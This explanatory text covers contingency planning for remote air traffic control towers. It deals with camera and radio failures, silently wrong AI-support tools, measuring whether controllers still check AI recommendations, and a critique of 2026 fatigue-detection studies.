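Suppose a turboprop is lined up on the runway, a light aircraft is three miles from landing and a vehicle is waiting to cross. Every camera screen goes black and an alarm sounds. A sensible plan would have the controller do the following:

1. She keeps the runway from filling up. The turboprop holds its position and the driver stays where he is.
2. She sends the light aircraft around, because the turboprop is in its way and she can no longer watch either of them.
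3. She checks what else has failed. The same link may carry her radio, the radar data and the controls for the runway lights.
4. She asks the approach controller to stop sending arrivals, and the supervisor calls the technicians.

If the radio still works, some traffic may be able to continue in degraded mode, much as it does in thick fog. Pilots and drivers report their positions, and the controller lets only one of them move at a time. If each movement takes ten minutes, the airport can handle six an hour. That may be enough for a small regional airport, but a busy one would lose most of its traffic. Light aircraft flying by sight would probably have to wait outside the area or land elsewhere.

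Sweden's air traffic control provider, LFV, announced this kind of reduced service after a loss of radar. In *Avbrott i radar/övervakningstjänst vid 7 flygplatser* (2024), it told pilots that controllers at seven airports would continue working under approved outage plans, but with less traffic. Pilots might need permission in advance, and controllers could not open areas for gliding.

If the radio fails too, the controller cannot tell the turboprop to hold or the light aircraft to go around, so an emergency radio that does not use the main link is one of the most valuable back-ups. The approach controller can also pass messages to arriving aircraft through a different transmitter.

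For a longer outage, controllers need another place to work, such as a mobile tower, a second centre, or the old tower if the airport has kept it. CANSO advises providers to work out how a fire, power cut or act of sabotage at a remote tower centre would affect all its airports. They may need a contingency centre some distance away, which could also serve as a training simulator. Controllers who train there will already know the desks if they have to use them in an outage. But if controllers need two hours to reach the centre, they can't use it to help aircraft already on their way.

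Pilots plan an alternate, an airport where they can land if the destination closes. If one remote tower centre serves both airports, its failure could close both at once. LFV's *Flight Planning to Aerodromes with Remote Air Traffic Service (ATS)* (2024) therefore recommends against choosing a destination and an alternate served from the same centre. Anyone who does so should first analyse the risk. In LFV's list, the Sundsvall centre serves both Örnsköldsvik and Sundsvall-Timrå, while the Stockholm centre serves Umeå. Under this recommendation, a pilot flying to Örnsköldsvik should prefer Umeå to Sundsvall-Timrå as the alternate.

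### When one camera goes

Losing one camera leaves a blank panel in the panorama. If 16 cameras share the full circle equally, each covers 22.5 degrees, or a strip about 400 metres wide at a distance of one kilometre. An aircraft taxiing across that strip at 15 knots would be out of sight for about 50 seconds.

The controller first works out what was in the missing strip. She can ask the pilots and drivers there to stop and report their positions, then point the zoom camera at the gap. This restores some of the view, but while the camera is pointed there, she can't use it to check an aircraft's wheels or examine debris.

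How much traffic can continue depends on which camera has failed. Losing the view of a car park changes hardly anything, but if the runway entrance is out of view, the controller may have to treat the runway as she would with no video at all. Operators can write a short plan for each camera, and should install overlapping cameras where a gap would do most harm. Spare parts and someone who can fit them have to be near the airport, which may be far from the controllers. Vardø airport, for example, is served from Bodø, 751 kilometres away in a straight line and 1,242 by road.

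If one of 16 cameras fails, the detection software loses the same strip of the view as the controller. If the software keeps running on the other 15, the controller may take the absence of alerts to mean that a runway entrance in the missing strip is clear. The display has to mark the area where alerts no longer work.

### When AI support keeps running but is wrong

Some failures are harder to deal with because they set off no alarm. If a storm turns a camera slightly on its mast, the picture may still look normal, but the software could place a vehicle 20 metres behind its true position, on the safe side of the holding line. The controller would then get no alert when the vehicle entered the runway. Duestad lists wrong or misleading information from the system among the new risks of multiple mode.

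A controller can notice such a fault only when the tool's output disagrees with other evidence. The label may sit beside the vehicle instead of on it, or the driver may report a position that doesn't match the map. The controller first has to make the traffic safe using what she can see and hear. Then she stops relying on the tool and tells her colleagues, because their software may have the same fault. She also has to reconsider any clearance still in force that she based on the tool's output.

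If an AI support tool fails, traffic can continue at the rate controllers can manage without it. The operator has to set that rate beforehand, based on recent simulator sessions. If the airport has built its timetable around the tool's help, some flights will have to wait. The back-up is mostly the controller's own skill, together with flight strips and sensors that the fault doesn't affect.

Technicians can look for hidden faults without waiting for a controller to spot one. Airports send vehicles to inspect the runway several times a day, and technicians can check that the software detects each one as it crosses the holding line. At four inspections a day, an operator would have 299 known crossings after 75 days. If the software detected them all, the operator could be 95 per cent confident that it detects at least 99 per cent of such crossings. This check could reveal a camera that has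 turned out of position the same morning, but it covers only familiar vehicles on planned trips.

### Monitoring the tool in service

Operators also need to know whether controllers still check the advice. A high acceptance rate can't tell them, as two invented tools show.

| Out of 1,000 recommendations | Good tool, careful checking | Worse tool, little checking |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 980 | 900 |
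| Wrong | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong and accepted | 0 | 80 |
| All accepted | 980 (98%) | 980 (98%) |

To tell these apart, someone has to judge a sample of recommendations afterwards, including accepted ones. Reviewers should not know which ones the controller accepted, since knowing this could sway their judgement. When a controller overrides the tool, a short reason such as "blocked taxiway" helps engineers find missing data. She should be able to enter it after the traffic has gone, and managers should not use it to assess her performance.

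Changes in the acceptance rate over time can be more useful than the rate itself. If controllers have been steadily accepting 95 per cent of 200 recommendations a day, chance alone would move the daily figure by about 1.5 percentage points, so a sudden drop to 90 per cent is worth investigating. The cause could be a software fault or just an unusual wind. A slow rise from 90 to 98 per cent with no change to the software is also worth investigating, because controllers may have stopped checking the recommendations.

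Operators should count false alerts and missed hazards separately. False alerts are easy to find in the log, but missed hazards leave no entry there, so operators have to look for them in incident reports, replays of recorded traffic and conversations with controllers. They should break down both counts by runway, time of day and kind of weather, because a system that works well overall may do badly on one taxiway at dusk.

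Planted errors in the simulator give the most direct measure of checking. If controllers catch 12 of 20, the catch rate is p = 12 ÷ 20, or 60 per cent. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit this result, where n is the number of errors and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The range for the share of planted errors that controllers catch is 39 to 78 per cent, so they may be missing anywhere from under a quarter to more than half. If they caught 9 of 20 the next year, the fall could easily be due to chance. Narrowing the range to about 10 percentage points either side of the estimate would take roughly 90 planted errors. The formula also treats each error as a separate trial, so one controller's results on 20 errors are weak evidence of how her colleagues would perform.

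The catch rate is more useful when combined with the tool's error rate. If reviewers find that 20 in 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a catch rate of 60 per cent means that controllers accept eight of the 20. The catch rate could be as high as 80 per cent or as low as 40, so the number accepted could be from four to twelve. This assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

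A software update can make all these figures outdated. Before installing one, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recorded traffic and examine every case where their outputs differ. The new version can then run in shadow mode, with its output hidden from the controllers. Once it goes live, the operator needs a quick way to restore the old version, and controllers need a briefing on what has changed.

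### Detecting fatigue

Long hours in front of screens could tire controllers and make them slower to notice these failures. Researchers have therefore tried to detect fatigue from eye movements and heartbeats. Two 2026 studies from the Civil Aviation Flight University of China tested this in a remote tower simulator, with participants wearing eye-tracking glasses and a heart sensor. The studies are not independent, because they share several researchers and much of their method.

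| | Pan and colleagues, March | Song and colleagues, June |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 instructors, 30 trainees | 6 instructors, 28 trainees |
| Length of each recording sample | 60 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Samples labelled alert | 2,655 | 5,157 |
| Samples labelled fatigued | 157 | 2,609 |

*Remote Tower Air Traffic Controller Multimodal Fatigue Detection* (Pan, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls its participants controllers, but most were trainees. Both studies recruited from the university rather than from working towers. Pan and colleagues' sessions started at 09:30 or 14:30 and lasted about 90 minutes, so they provide little evidence about fatigue at the end of a night shift.

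*Dual-Stream Fusion of Eye-Tracking and ECG Signals for Fatigue Detection* (Song, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how such a detector might perform. When the same people appeared in the training and test data, the detector identified 83 per cent of the fatigued samples. For new people, it identified only 23 per cent, and the result varied greatly from person to person. Its overall accuracy on new people was 71 per cent, but a program that labelled every sample "alert" would have been right 66 per cent of the time.

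Even the 83 per cent is probably too high. The five-second samples began every two seconds, so neighbouring ones overlapped, and some of the test data was nearly identical to the training data. The labels are also rough, because participants rated their tiredness after each scenario and the researchers gave every sample from that scenario the same label.

Pan and colleagues also found that their detector performed markedly worse on new people. In both studies, adjusting the detector with some of the new person's recordings improved results. Song and colleagues warn that their calibrated results may also be optimistic, because overlapping samples could again end up in both the calibration and test data. They suggest calibrating on an earlier recording or a separate scenario instead.

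That need for personal recordings makes privacy harder to protect. Pan and colleagues anonymised their data and let volunteers withdraw without penalty. But a detector calibrated to one controller needs recordings that are linked to her, and she may not feel free to refuse if her employer asks for them. European data protection law gives health data special protection, and regulators doubt that employees can usually consent freely to their employers' requests.

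Controllers also have practical reasons to object. A heart sensor could pick up signs of an illness that threatens the medical certificate they need to work. After an incident, managers could use eye-tracking records to blame a controller for not looking at the right screen. An operator could reduce these risks by showing the results only to the controller and deleting the recordings after each shift. But a controller too tired to notice a vehicle may also judge poorly whether to act on a fatigue warning, and alerting a supervisor instead would give up some of that privacy. Scheduled breaks avoid this choice because everyone gets them, whether or not a sensor detects fatigue.
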